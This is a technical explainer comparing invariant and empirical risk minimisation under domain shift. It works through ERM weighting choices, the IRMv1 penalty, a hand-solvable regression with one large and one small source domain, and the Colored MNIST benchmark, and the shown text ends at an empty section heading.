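# Invariant risk minimisation versus empirical risk minimisation under domain shift

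## ERM, IRM and what it means to win on a held-out domain

Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) and invariant risk minimisation (IRM) are two ways of training a model on data from several places, such as patient records from several hospitals. ERM minimises the model's average error on the training data. IRM also seeks low error, but restricts the model to relationships between input and label that hold in every one of those places. The choice between them matters under domain shift, when the data a model handles in use follow a different distribution from its training data.

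*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) explains the problem with cows and camels. Most photographs of cows show green pasture and most photographs of camels show desert, so a neural network can reach a low training error by classifying the landscape. It then fails on a cow standing on a beach. If the photographs come from two countries, and 80% of the cows stand on grass in one and 90% in the other, grass predicts cows well in both, but not equally well. That difference is a warning that the link might not hold somewhere else. The link between the animal's shape and its label shows no such difference. Shuffling the two collections together, which is common practice in machine learning, hides the warning.

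Each country here is a source domain, which is a training data set with its own distribution. Writers on IRM usually call it an "environment". A held-out domain is one that researchers use only to test the model, keeping all of its data, even unlabelled inputs, out of training. Since most studies have only a handful of domains, researchers usually hold out each in turn and train on the rest. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020), the paper behind the DomainBed test suite, does this, and *From Single-Hospital to Multi-Centre Applications* (Rockenschaub, Hilbert and colleagues, 2023) does the same with four databases of intensive-care stays. Researchers train a new model for each held-out domain, so four results for "ERM" come from four different models trained by the same method.

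### The two versions of ERM

Write $e$ for a source domain, $m$ for the number of source domains, and $n_e$ for the number of examples in domain $e$. The $i$-th example there has an input $x_i^e$ and a label $y_i^e$. A model $f$ turns inputs into predictions, and a loss function $\ell$ scores how bad each prediction is. The mean loss of the model in domain $e$ is then

$$R_e(f)=\frac{1}{n_e}\sum_{i=1}^{n_e}\ell\big(f(x_i^e),\,y_i^e\big).$$

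Pooled ERM puts all $n=n_1+\dots+n_m$ examples in one heap and minimises the average loss over the heap. Because $n_eR_e(f)$ is just the total loss in domain $e$, the same objective is a weighted sum of domain means:

$$\min_f\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell\big(f(x_i),\,y_i\big)\;=\;\min_f\ \sum_{e=1}^{m}\frac{n_e}{n}\,R_e(f).$$

The weights $n_e/n$ can be very unequal. After their general exclusions, Rockenschaub and colleagues had 20,636 stays from the Dutch database AUMCdb, 32,338 from the Swiss HiRID, 182,774 from the American eICU and 75,652 from the American MIMIC IV. Holding out MIMIC IV and pooling the other three databases gives eICU 78% of the weight, HiRID 14% and AUMCdb 9%.

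Domain-balanced ERM minimises the plain average of the domain means instead:

$$\min_f\ \frac{1}{m}\sum_{e=1}^{m}R_e(f).$$

Each of the three databases now has a weight of one third, so a single Dutch stay counts almost nine times as much as a single eICU stay. If the source domains have the same number of examples, the two versions of ERM are identical.

### IRM and its practical version

IRM grew out of invariant causal prediction, a method Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen introduced in *Causal inference using invariant prediction* (2015; journal version 2016). The method searches for sets of variables whose relationship with the target stays the same across environments. The complete set of the target's direct causes has this property as long as nobody intervenes on the target itself. In 2019, Arjovsky and colleagues extended the idea to learned features because the older search handled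 only linear models, slowed exponentially as variables were added, and needed variables with a causal meaning, which pixels lack.

IRM splits the model into two parts, $f=w\circ\Phi$. The representation $\Phi$ turns an input into features, and the classifier $w$ turns the features into a prediction. The objective is

$$\min_{\Phi,\,w}\ \sum_{e=1}^{m}R_e(w\circ\Phi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad w\in\arg\min_{\bar w}\,R_e(\bar w\circ\Phi)\ \text{ for every source domain } e.$$

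Here $\bar w$ stands for any alternative classifier, and $\arg\min$ for the set of classifiers with the lowest loss in domain $e$. To check the constraint for a given representation, one would train the best possible classifier on it separately in each domain and see whether a single $w$ is among the best in all of them. For common losses such as squared error and cross-entropy, the constraint means that inputs with the same features must have the same expected label in every domain. Lopez-Paz (2026), one of IRM's inventors, restates it in *Against All Likelihood* as conditional independence, meaning that once the features are known, the domain gives no further information about the label.

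The background in the animal photographs fails this check. If each country has as many camels as cows, and camels there stand on sand as often as cows stand on grass, a green photograph shows a cow with probability 0.8 in one country and 0.9 in the other. No single classifier based on background alone is therefore best in both. A representation that ignores the photograph would pass the check but could not distinguish cows from camels. The loss term in the objective is meant to rule that out and to favour features that are both stable and informative, such as the animal's shape.

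Solving the constrained problem directly is hard, because every candidate $\Phi$ requires a fresh minimisation in every domain. Arjovsky and colleagues get around this by noticing a redundancy. With a linear classifier, one can double $w$ and halve $\Phi$ without changing any prediction, so one may as well fix $w$ and leave all the learning to $\Phi$. Their practical version, IRMv1, fixes $w$ at the number 1:

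$$\min_{\Phi}\ \sum_{e=1}^{m}\Big[R_e(\Phi)+\lambda\,\big\|\nabla_{w\,|\,w=1}\,R_e(w\cdot\Phi)\big\|^2\Big].$$

$\Phi$ now outputs the prediction itself, and $w$ is a "dummy" classifier fixed at 1. Multiplying by 1 changes nothing, and training never updates $w$, as Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026) stress in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*. The dummy lets us take a derivative with respect to it. The gradient $\nabla_{w|w=1}R_e(w\cdot\Phi)$ measures how quickly the loss in domain $e$ would change if all of the model's outputs were scaled slightly up or down. If the gradient is zero and the loss is convex, no rescaling would reduce the loss in that domain. The weight $\lambda$ controls how heavily a non-zero gradient is penalised. At $\lambda=0$ the objective is domain-balanced ERM (with a sum instead of a mean, but the same minimiser).

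The penalty's effect can be calculated for a model that uses only the background, $\Phi=c\cdot b$, with squared error as the loss. Here $b$ is $+1$ for green and $-1$ for beige, and the label is $+1$ for cow and $-1$ for camel. The gradient is $2c(c-0.6)$ in the 80% country and $2c(c-0.8)$ in the 90% country. Domain-balanced ERM gives $c=0.7$, where the gradients are $+0.14$ and $-0.14$. Pooled ERM would give a value closer to 0.6 or 0.8, depending on which country supplied more photographs. Both gradients vanish only at $c=0$, where the model ignores the background.

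Up to about $\lambda=25$, the solution that minimises the penalised objective still has $c$ close to 0.7. Beyond that, $c$ drops abruptly to almost zero. IRM with a small penalty weight can therefore give nearly the same solution as ERM, so comparing the two requires a rule for choosing $\lambda$.

The dummy classifier is also a weaker check than the original constraint, because it tests only whether rescaling the outputs by a single number would lower the loss in each domain. Arjovsky and colleagues prove that a scalar dummy is enough for linear predictors, but they warn that in general a predictor can have a penalty of zero without being invariant.

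### The proper control

Pooled ERM weights each domain by $n_e/n$, whereas IRM weights domains equally and adds an invariance constraint. If IRM does better on a held-out hospital that resembles the smallest source, equal weighting alone might explain the improvement. Domain-balanced ERM is the right control because it has IRM's weights but no constraint. For IRMv1, this control is the same code with $\lambda=0$.

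Papers use "ERM" loosely for both pooled and domain-balanced training. Arjovsky and colleagues introduce ERM as training on merged data, then a few lines later treat it as the case of equal domain weights. Krueger, Caballero and colleagues (2020), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*, weight each domain by the size of its data set, which is pooled ERM. Zhu, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift*, call their baseline "pooling-ERM", but their formula averages the domain means, so it is domain-balanced. Teterwak and colleagues (2023), in *ERM++*, give the objective as an average over all samples but draw each training batch equally from every source domain, which in effect gives the domains equal weight.

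Qiao and Low (2024), in *Understanding Domain Generalization*, distinguish the two as "environment-balanced" and "environment-agnostic" ERM. Rockenschaub and colleagues likewise state that their ERM matches ordinary pooled training only if the domains are equally large or the examples are weighted to compensate. A published comparison of "ERM" with IRM may therefore already include the right control, even if it isn't labelled as such. The baseline's name doesn't show which version was used, so readers have to check how the training batches were put together.

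### What changes between domains

Under covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, $P(X)$, differs between domains, but the rule from input to label, $P(Y\mid X)$, stays the same. For example, one wildlife camera may take mostly night pictures and another mostly day pictures, but a fox gets the same label in both. Krueger and colleagues explain that IRM has little to offer here because a representation that keeps the whole input already satisfies IRM's constraint. With plenty of data and a flexible enough model, ERM's solution therefore satisfies it too. Ahuja, Wang and colleagues (2020) show formally in *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* that the two methods approach the same solution under covariate shift as the data grow.

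Under posterior drift, $P(Y\mid X)$ differs between domains. Zhu and colleagues give the example of annotators who read the same sentence and disagree about whether it is offensive. If each annotator is a domain, no single function of the sentence can be right for all of them. Zhu and colleagues propose giving the model information about the domain when it predicts, such as the annotator's age. ERM and IRM, as defined above, don't receive this information, which limits how well they can perform.

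IRM was designed to handle a spurious feature that predicts the label in the source domains but whose relationship with the label changes from one domain to the next. Grunenwald and colleagues distinguish three ways such a feature can arise. The label may produce the feature, a hidden common cause may influence both, or the way people collected the examples may have favoured certain pairings, as with cows and pasture. In general, a changing spurious feature also changes $P(Y\mid X)$, which makes it a special kind of posterior drift. Unlike in the case of the disagreeing annotators, some other part of the input keeps a fixed and useful relationship with the label, which IRM can try to find.

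Whether the cow photographs favour IRM depends on how well the stable features predict the label by themselves. If every picture shows the whole animal in good light, the picture determines the label, the background adds no information, and the shift is, strictly speaking, only covariate shift. A network trained on limited data may still learn the landscape shortcut, but the invariance constraint does not exclude a model that uses everything in the picture. It begins to exclude such models once the animals are blurred or some of the labels are wrong, because the background then carries extra information about the label, and the amount depends on the country.

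### Four meanings of "wins"

Suppose two training methods give the following accuracies on three held-out regions (the numbers are invented):

| Held-out region | Test examples | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | 1,000 | 90% | 80% |
| Centre | 1,000 | 90% | 80% |
| South | 8,000 | 60% | 75% |

Averaged over examples, B wins 76% to 66%, because most of the examples come from the South. Averaged over domains, A wins 80% to 78.3%. On the worst domain, B wins 75% to 60%. A hospital that only needs a model for its own domain can ignore the averages, and should choose A if it is in the North and B if it is in the South.

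Benchmarks and theory do not use the same meaning. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz report the average over held-out domains. Zhu and colleagues likewise aim at the expected error on a new domain drawn at random, and they treat good performance on one fixed test domain as a separate problem. Arjovsky and colleagues state a much harsher goal for IRM, a low value of

$$R^{\mathrm{OOD}}(f)=\max_{e\in\mathcal{E}_{\mathrm{all}}}R_e(f),$$

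where $\mathcal{E}_{\mathrm{all}}$ is the set of all related domains, including hypothetical ones that nobody has measured, and $R_e$ now means the expected loss in a domain, not the average over a sample. An experiment can only report the worst of the few domains it tested, and that figure will tend to flatter the model.

IRM is designed to discard some predictive features because they may fail in a new domain. It should therefore do worse than ERM on held-out domains where those features still work, and a poor average over such domains is weak evidence about how it would do on a domain where their relationship to the label reverses. Similarly, a large win for IRM on a domain built to make those features fail is not enough to decide which model to deploy, because that also depends on how likely such a domain is.

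## A regression with one large and one small source domain

Arjovsky and colleagues introduce IRM with a regression that one can solve by hand, and Lopez-Paz returned to it in December 2026. A target $Y$ has one cause, $X_1$, and one effect, $X_2$:

$$X_1\leftarrow N(0,s),\qquad Y\leftarrow X_1+N(0,s),\qquad X_2\leftarrow Y+N(0,1).$$

$N(0,s)$ stands for fresh noise with mean zero and variance $s$. $X_2$ is like the reading of an instrument that measures $Y$ with an error of variance 1. The source domains differ only in $s$, which sets how much $X_1$ and $Y$ vary.

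For a given $X_1$, the expected value of $Y$ is $X_1$ in every domain, so a regression on $X_1$ alone always has the coefficient 1. A regression on both inputs has coefficients $1/(1+s)$ and $s/(1+s)$, which change from domain to domain. The reading is a good guide to $Y$ when $Y$ varies a lot compared with the instrument's error, and a poor one when $Y$ hardly varies. That makes $X_1$ the invariant feature and $X_2$ the spurious one, even though nothing is wrong with the instrument. (The 2019 paper prints these coefficients with the standard deviation where the variance belongs. Lopez-Paz has the variance.)

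### ERM depends only on the average variance

A linear predictor $\alpha_1X_1+\alpha_2X_2$ makes the error

$$Y-\alpha_1X_1-\alpha_2X_2=(1-\alpha_1-\alpha_2)\,X_1+(1-\alpha_2)\,N_Y-\alpha_2N_2,$$

where $N_Y$ and $N_2$ are the noise terms in $Y$ and $X_2$. The three pieces are independent, so their variances add up. The risk, meaning the expected squared error, in a domain with variance $s$ is

$$R_s=s(1-\alpha_1-\alpha_2)^2+s(1-\alpha_2)^2+\alpha_2^2.$$

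For a fixed predictor this is a straight line in $s$. If ERM gives source domain $e$ the weight $p_e$, with the weights adding up to 1, its objective is therefore the same expression with $s$ replaced by the weighted average

$$a=\sum_e p_e s_e.$$

ERM has the same objective on two equally weighted domains with variances 1 and 3 as on a single domain with variance 2. Averaging removes the difference between the domains, which IRM uses.

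Setting $\alpha_1=1-\alpha_2$ removes the first term, and the rest is smallest at $\alpha_2=a/(1+a)$. ERM's coefficients are therefore $1/(1+a)$ on $X_1$ and $a/(1+a)$ on $X_2$. The size of a domain matters only through its weight in $a$. (This ignores sampling error, which is small when thousands of examples determine two coefficients.)

### When ERM beats the invariant predictor

With these coefficients, ERM's risk in a domain with variance $s$ is $(s+a^2)/(1+a)^2$. The invariant predictor, $\hat Y=X_1$, has risk $s$. Comparing the two shows that ERM wins whenever

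$$s>\frac{a}{a+2}.$$

The right-hand side is always below 1, so ERM wins in any domain of this kind where $s$ is at least 1, whatever the source domains were. The right-hand side is also always below $a$, and the noisiest source domain has a variance of at least $a$, so ERM wins there under any weighting.

Arjovsky and colleagues use source domains with variances 10 and 20. With equal weights, $a=15$ and ERM's coefficients are 0.06 and 0.94. Its risks in the two source domains are 0.92 and 0.96, compared with 10 and 20 for the invariant predictor. ERM would also have the lower risk in every held-out domain with $s$ above 0.88, provided that the instrument still works.

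The case for invariance in this example depends entirely on that proviso. If only $s$ could change, ERM would have the lower worst-case risk over any set of domains that included the sources. The risk of IRM's predictor rises one for one with $s$, and ERM's rises more slowly. Arjovsky and colleagues write that IRM's predictor works well at all noise levels, which is true in squared error only relative to the noise in the target. Their stronger argument is that the equation for $X_2$ can also change between domains. If someone replaces the reading with the constant $10^6$, for instance, ERM's error becomes enormous, while the invariant predictor ignores the reading and still has risk $s$. Any linear predictor that uses the reading has unbounded risk over such changes. Among those that ignore it, the invariant predictor has the lowest risk, and it is the only one whose risk stays bounded if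 the equation for $X_1$ can change in the same way.

### Nine thousand examples against one thousand

Suppose the large source domain has 9,000 examples with $s=4$ and the small one has 1,000 with $s=0.25$. The ratio of sizes is about the same as that between eICU and AUMCdb, the largest and smallest intensive-care databases that Rockenschaub and colleagues used. The example is invented, and every figure below comes from the formulas above.

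Pooled ERM has $a=0.9\times4+0.1\times0.25=3.625$, which gives coefficients of 0.22 on $X_1$ and 0.78 on $X_2$. Domain-balanced ERM has $a=2.125$ and coefficients of 0.32 and 0.68. The table gives their risks in each domain, along with the lowest risk any linear predictor could reach there.

| Domain | Best possible | Pooled ERM | Domain-balanced ERM | Invariant predictor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large source, $s=4$ | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.87 | 4.00 |
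| Small source, $s=0.25$ | 0.20 | 0.63 | 0.49 | 0.25 |
| Held out, $s=0.6$ | 0.38 | 0.64 | 0.52 | 0.60 |
| Held out, $s=1$, reading stuck at 0 | 1.00 | 1.61 | 1.46 | 1.00 |
| Held out, $s=1$, reading reversed | 0.50 | 6.25 | 5.13 | 1.00 |

In the large source domain, pooled ERM is almost as good as a model trained for that domain alone, and the invariant predictor's risk is five times as high. In the small source domain, the invariant predictor does better than both versions of ERM, even though both were trained on data from that domain.

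The held-out domain with $s=0.6$ lies between the thresholds for pooled ERM (0.64) and domain-balanced ERM (0.52). Pooled ERM loses to the invariant predictor there, 0.64 to 0.60, while domain-balanced ERM beats it, 0.52 to 0.60. Two research groups with the same data and held-out domain could therefore reach opposite conclusions about whether invariance helps, only because they built their training batches differently.

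The last row replaces the third equation by $X_2\leftarrow -Y+N(0,1)$, as if the instrument were wired backwards. Both versions of ERM do far worse than the invariant predictor. Some of the extra error comes from the coefficient on $X_1$, which training lowered because the reading $X_2$ normally carries part of the same information. Once the sign of the reading is reversed, it no longer compensates for that lower coefficient.

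### Why ERM wins where it does

ERM can outperform IRM in a particular domain for two reasons. The weights may have pulled its coefficients towards the ones that suit that domain. Or the spurious feature may be so informative there that even a badly chosen coefficient predicts better than ignoring the feature.

The formula for the risk separates these. As long as $\alpha_1=1-\alpha_2$, which holds for ERM and for the invariant predictor, and the reading works normally, ERM's advantage over the invariant predictor is

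$$s-R_s=\frac{s^2}{1+s}-(1+s)\Big(\alpha_2-\frac{s}{1+s}\Big)^2.$$

The first term is how much the reading improves prediction in that domain with the ideal coefficient, $s/(1+s)$. It does not depend on the source domains or their sizes. The second term is how much worse prediction gets when the coefficient was chosen for some other mixture of domains, so it depends on the weights.

In the large source domain, the reading can reduce risk by up to 3.2. Pooled ERM misses only 0.001 of this reduction because of a poor coefficient, and domain-balanced ERM misses 0.07. Nearly all of ERM's advantage there therefore comes from the information in the reading, and very little from the 90% weight. At $s=0.6$, the reading can reduce risk by only 0.225. The coefficient mismatch adds 0.267 to pooled ERM's risk, enough to turn its advantage into a disadvantage, but adds only 0.149 to the risk of domain-balanced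 ERM.

Equal weights shrink the large domain's hold on the coefficient, but they don't remove the incentive to use the reading, because the reading lowers the error in both source domains. The average variance $a$ has to lie somewhere between 0.25 and 4. The coefficient on $X_2$ therefore lies between 0.2 and 0.8 under any weighting:

| How ERM weights the domains | Weight on large domain | Coefficient on $X_2$ | ERM wins if $s$ exceeds |
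|---|---|---|---|
| Minimise the worst source risk | 100% | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| Pooled | 90% | 0.78 | 0.64 |
| Domain-balanced | 50% | 0.68 | 0.52 |
| Equalise the excess over the best possible risk | 33% | 0.60 | 0.43 |
| Small domain only | 0% | 0.20 | 0.11 |

Between 0.11 and 0.67, the winner depends on the weights. If the instrument works, ERM always wins above that range and always loses below it. If the reading is reversed, ERM always loses.

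In the first row, training for the worst source domain relies on the reading even more than pooled ERM does, because the noisy domain has the higher risk whatever the coefficients and so gets all the weight. Arjovsky and colleagues discuss subtracting a baseline from each domain's risk, which prevents this and leads to the fourth row. They also prove, under standard regularity conditions, that minimising the worst source-domain risk amounts to minimising some weighted average of the risks, with or without baselines. Minimising the worst source-domain risk can't bring the coefficient on $X_2$ down to zero either.

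Equal weights do not always reduce the use of a shortcut. They increase the small domain's influence, which reduces the use of the shortcut only if the shortcut happens to be weaker there. If the sizes are swapped, so that the domain with $s=0.25$ has the 9,000 examples, pooled ERM has $a=0.625$ and a coefficient of 0.38 on the reading. Equal weights raise that coefficient to 0.68. In a held-out domain with $s=0.4$, pooled ERM then has a risk of 0.30, compared with 0.40 for the invariant predictor and 0.50 for domain-balanced ERM.

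### What the IRM penalty does with the same data

ERM stops where the weighted average of the domains' gradients is zero, so the individual gradients can still point in opposite directions. Scaling pooled ERM's predictions up slightly changes the squared error at a rate of $-0.13$ in the large domain and $+1.14$ in the small one. These rates cancel when weighted by 0.9 and 0.1. IRMv1 penalises each domain's rate separately.

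For a predictor with coefficients $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$, the gradient with respect to the dummy classifier is

$$g_s=2\Big\{s\big[(\alpha_1+\alpha_2)^2+\alpha_2^2-\alpha_1-2\alpha_2\big]+\alpha_2^2\Big\}.$$

This too is a straight line in $s$. If it is zero at two different values of $s$, it is zero everywhere, so the part in square brackets and the part outside must both be zero. The part outside is $\alpha_2^2$, so $\alpha_2=0$. The brackets then reduce to $\alpha_1^2-\alpha_1=0$, so $\alpha_1$ is 1 or 0. Therefore, only the invariant predictor and the predictor that always outputs zero have zero penalty. The zero predictor has risk $2s$, twice that of the invariant predictor, so the loss term in the objective favours the invariant predictor. This result does not depend on the sizes of the domains or the strength of the shortcut. Two domains are enough here as long as their variances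 differ at all.

With a finite penalty weight $\lambda$, IRMv1 only approximates the invariant predictor, and in this example it approaches it slowly as $\lambda$ grows. Combining a small coefficient $\alpha_2$ on the reading $X_2$ with a slightly lower one on $X_1$ changes the gradients only in proportion to $\alpha_2^2$, so the penalty grows as $\alpha_2^4$. The remaining coefficient on $X_2$ therefore shrinks roughly as $\lambda^{-1/3}$. At $\lambda=1{,}000$ the best coefficients are about 0.99 on $X_1$ and 0.08 on $X_2$. At $\lambda=100{,}000$, the ratio of the penalty and loss weights in the sample code that Arjovsky and colleagues published, the coefficient on $X_2$ is still about 0.02.

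An incomplete penalty isn't necessarily harmful. In the held-out domain with $s=0.6$, the solution at $\lambda=1{,}000$ has a risk of 0.517, a little better than domain-balanced ERM's 0.524 and clearly better than the invariant predictor's 0.60. When the reading reverses, however, its risk is 1.18 instead of 1.00. Even in a two-coefficient regression, "IRM" covers a range of predictors, and which one does best depends on the held-out domain.

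### The penalty is noisy in small domains

All of this assumes that one knows the gradients exactly. In practice one has to estimate them from examples, and small domains then cause a problem of their own. Each example contributes $2\big(f(x)-y\big)f(x)$ to the gradient. Call the true mean of these contributions in domain $e$ $g_e$ and their variance $V_e$. The obvious estimate averages the contributions of all $n_e$ examples and squares the result. But the expected square of an average is its squared mean plus its variance:

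$$\mathbb{E}\big[\hat g_e^{\,2}\big]=g_e^2+\frac{V_e}{n_e}.$$

The estimated penalty is therefore too high on average, even for a perfectly invariant predictor. If two domains have the same $V_e$ and one has a ninth as many samples, its excess is nine times larger.

For the invariant predictor in this regression, each contribution is $-2X_1N_Y$, with mean zero and variance $4s^2$, which is 64 in the large domain and 0.25 in the small one. With all the examples, the excess is 0.007 in the large domain and 0.00025 in the small one. The small domain has the smaller excess only because its data vary so little. If $s$ were 1 in both domains, the excess would be 0.0004 in the large domain and 0.004 in the small one.

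Training with small random batches makes the excess much larger, because the batch size $b$ replaces $n_e$. Suppose each step uses 100 examples from each domain and squares the batch gradients directly. For the invariant predictor, the two estimated penalties then sum to 0.64 on average instead of zero. The zero predictor has no such excess, because every example contributes exactly zero to its gradient. Once $\lambda$ exceeds about 6.6, the expected objective is therefore lower for the zero predictor than for the invariant one, even though the loss term is meant to rank the invariant predictor first.

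Computing the average gradient separately on two halves of the batch and multiplying the results removes this bias. Because the halves are independent, the expected product is $g_e\times g_e=g_e^2$, with no variance term. Arjovsky and colleagues recommend this, and their sample code does it by shuffling each domain's examples and putting alternate ones in each half. *Unfolding without Iterations, Adversaries, or Surrogates* (2026), which is not about IRM, describes the same bias in another squared gradient and the same remedy. It also suggests clipping negative estimates at a minimum value to make training more stable, although this brings back some bias.

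The two halves should not share any examples. Two batches drawn independently from the same 1,000 examples will have a few in common, which on average restores an excess of $V_e/n_e$. Splitting also does not remove the random scatter in the estimate. With batches of 100 from the large domain, the estimate for the invariant predictor has the correct mean of zero, but its standard deviation across steps is 1.28, and a large $\lambda$ multiplies this scatter. Larger batches average out more of it, but a small domain has fewer examples to fill them.

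### How much weight should a small domain get?

*Sampling and Loss Weights in Multi-Domain Training* (Salmani, Worah and colleagues, 2025) explains that weighting by size is the right choice if the model will meet the domains in the same proportions as in training, while equal weights suit someone who cares equally about every domain. The paper also separates loss weights from sampling weights, which practitioners often treat as one decision. Loss weights determine how much each domain counts in the objective, while sampling weights determine how many of its examples go into each batch, which affects how noisy the training steps are. One can therefore draw extra examples from a domain to reduce noise without changing its influence on the final model.

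Salmani and colleagues also show that a domain's size is a poor measure of its reliability. If all domains follow the same linear rule and differ only in label noise, the best loss weight for each domain is inversely proportional to its noise variance. In simulated regressions with 1,000 inputs and noise variances of 1 and 20, weights estimated during training brought the model closer to the true rule. They saw a similar benefit with handwritten digits after flipping 20% of the labels in one of two groups.

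This is nearly the opposite of what squared error does in the example above, where the noisy domain dominates partly because its errors are large. But weighting by reliability doesn't solve the shortcut problem, because the theorem assumes one shared rule, which holds for $X_1$ alone but not for $X_1$ and $X_2$ together. Weighting each pooled example by $1/s$ lowers $a$ from 3.625 to 1.6, but the reading still gets a coefficient of 0.62.

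*Negatives-Dominant Contrastive Learning for Generalization in Imbalanced Domains* (Cao, Liu and Chen, 2026) argues that domains with many samples dominate training and effectively absorb the small ones, and it reports larger losses in minor domains on toy data. The regression suggests that the gap between a domain's loss and its lowest achievable risk is more informative than the loss itself. Pooled ERM has a lower risk in the small domain (0.63) than in the large one (0.80), but its shortfall is greater in the small domain, where a risk of 0.20 was possible.

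Cao and colleagues also compared ERM with IRM on image collections with uneven class frequencies. In the mildest of their three settings, IRM averaged 76.6% accuracy on VLCS to ERM's 74.4%, while ERM averaged 82.2% on PACS to IRM's 81.2%. They used DomainBed's training procedure, which draws equally from every source domain, so their ERM was already domain-balanced. The gaps, which are small and in opposite directions, therefore can't come from larger domains getting more weight.

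*Domain-Adapted Diffusion Models for Conditional Independence Testing* (2026) gives each source domain an adjustable weight, separate from its number of examples. It sets the weights to minimise the expected loss on the target domain, where the model will be used and for which some data are available. In the regression, the ideal weights for $s=0.6$ would put 9% on the large domain and 91% on the small one, almost the reverse of pooling. Each example from the small domain would then count about 87 times as much as one from the large domain, and ERM would reach the best possible risk of 0.375.

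Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Chaos Is a LADDER*, use no labels from the target domain. They train a separate classifier for each source domain, use unlabelled inputs from the target domain to find the most similar sources, and average the outputs of those sources' classifiers. They report gains in accuracy on satellite images and wildlife photographs. A similar idea would work in the regression, because the variance of $X_1$ in the target domain reveals $s$. For $s=0.6$ the nearest source is the small one, and a model trained only on that source has a risk of 0.42, lower than that of either version of ERM or the invariant predictor.

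Zuo and Wang (2026), in *Environment-Adaptive Covariate Selection*, use unlabelled inputs to choose which features the model should use. They point out that the best set of features depends on the shift. In simulations and two applications, their method predicted better than fixed sets of features, including sets restricted to causal or invariant ones. This supports the idea that ERM can win because a spurious feature carries useful information.

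Reweighting the sources, however, cannot correct for a reversed reading. Unlabelled inputs would reveal the reversal, because $X_1$ and $X_2$ would now be negatively correlated, but every weighted average of the source predictors has a coefficient of at least 0.2 on the reading. With $s=1$, even the average with the smallest coefficient has a risk of 1.64, against 1.00 for the invariant predictor.

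## Colored MNIST: a test built so that the shortcut reverses

In the regression, the strongest argument for IRM was that the link between the reading and the target might break. Arjovsky and colleagues designed an image test, Colored MNIST, around such a break. They coloured the images in MNIST, a standard collection of small greyscale handwritten digits, so that colour predicts the label well in two source domains but the correlation reverses in the held-out one. IRM beats ERM on this test by a large margin. Later work shows how much that margin depends on tuning and on the details of the construction.

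### How each image gets its label and colour

The construction has three steps:

1. Digits 0 to 4 get the provisional label 0, and digits 5 to 9 get the provisional label 1.
2. A random 25% of the labels flip. The result is the final label, which the model has to predict.
3. Images with final label 1 become red and images with final label 0 become green, except that a random share get the opposite colour. This share is 20% in the first source domain, 10% in the second and 90% in the held-out domain.

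The colour therefore agrees with the label in 80% and 90% of the source images, but in only 10% of the held-out ones.

A model that uses only the digit's shape can reach at most 75% accuracy in any domain. Even if it recognises every digit and so recovers every provisional label, a quarter of those labels were flipped to produce the final ones, and the shape doesn't show which.

The order of steps 2 and 3 is essential. The colour depends on the final label, so it carries information about the label flips that the shape does not. If the colour depended on the provisional label, it would add no information about the final label once the digit was correctly recognised, and the shift would be only covariate shift.

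As it is, the shape favours one label by odds of 3 to 1, and the colour by 4 to 1 or 9 to 1, depending on the source domain. When they conflict, the best guess in either source domain is the label the colour favours. Colour and shape together therefore allow an average accuracy of at most 85% on the source domains, the same as colour alone. Reweighting the domains cannot help ERM here, because the colour's average agreement with the label stays between 80% and 90% under any weights. The choice between pooled and domain-balanced ERM, which decided some of the comparisons in the regression, is thus unimportant in this test.

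Suppose a model recognises every digit and, when colour and shape conflict, follows the colour in a share $q$ of cases. In a domain where the colour agrees with the label at rate $r$, its accuracy is

$$0.75+q\,(r-0.75).$$

Using colour at all helps if $r$ is above 75% and hurts if $r$ is below 75%, whatever the value of $q$. ERM should therefore do better than IRM on a new domain where the colour agrees with the label 85% of the time. In the held-out domain, they agree only 10% of the time, far below 75%.

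### The 2019 result

Arjovsky and colleagues trained each model ten times and reported these average accuracies:

| Model | Source domains | Held-out domain |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| ERM on greyscale images | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Best possible shape-only model | 75% | 75% |

ERM's accuracy is 16.6 points higher than IRM's in the source domains and 49.8 points lower in the held-out domain. The greyscale model, which has no access to colour, beats IRM in both. Removing colour is therefore the better choice when it is already known to be the shortcut. IRM is for cases where nobody knows which feature to remove, and in this test it recovered most of the greyscale model's accuracy without being given that information.

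ERM's 87.4% is higher than the 85% that colour and shape allow, so the network must have memorised some training images. IRM's accuracy falls by 3.9 points between the source and held-out domains, which suggests it still uses colour a little. Arjovsky and colleagues also plotted, for each domain, how often the label was 1 at each level of the network's output. A perfectly invariant model would have the same curve in every domain. IRM's curves were much closer together than ERM's, but they separated at extreme outputs, where there were few examples to learn from.

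The test is also easier than it looks because the distribution of digits and the label frequencies are the same in all three domains. Arjovsky and colleagues note that methods which match the distribution of features within each class could therefore, in principle, solve it just as well. Those methods would fail if the mix of digits changed too.

### How large the penalty has to be

As with the cow photographs, IRMv1 stops using the shortcut only if the penalty weight $\lambda$ is large. With unlimited data, ERM's predictor has an average cross-entropy loss of 0.35, compared with 0.56 for the best shape-only predictor. The gradient of ERM's loss with respect to the dummy classifier is $+0.058$ in the 80% domain and $-0.058$ in the 90% domain, so the squared gradient is only 0.0033 in each. Switching to the shape-only predictor therefore raises the loss by 0.21 per domain and lowers the weighted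 penalty by $0.0033\lambda$, which reduces the objective only if $\lambda$ exceeds about 62. Even then, a compromise between the two predictors might have a lower objective than either.

A very large $\lambda$ causes a different problem. As in the regression, a model that always outputs zero incurs no penalty, and here it gives each label a probability of 50%. In the same idealised problem, once $\lambda$ exceeds roughly 100, gradient descent can settle near this model. At $\lambda=10{,}000$, the probabilities where it settles differ from 50% by about 0.005 percentage points. In theory this difference still follows the shape, but in practice training noise can easily overwhelm it, and accuracy then falls to about 50% in every domain.

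An untrained network's outputs tend to be close to zero, and applying the full penalty from the first step risks keeping them there. DomainBed's version of IRM applies the full penalty only after a warm-up, which lasts 500 steps by default.

### What happens when someone has to choose the settings

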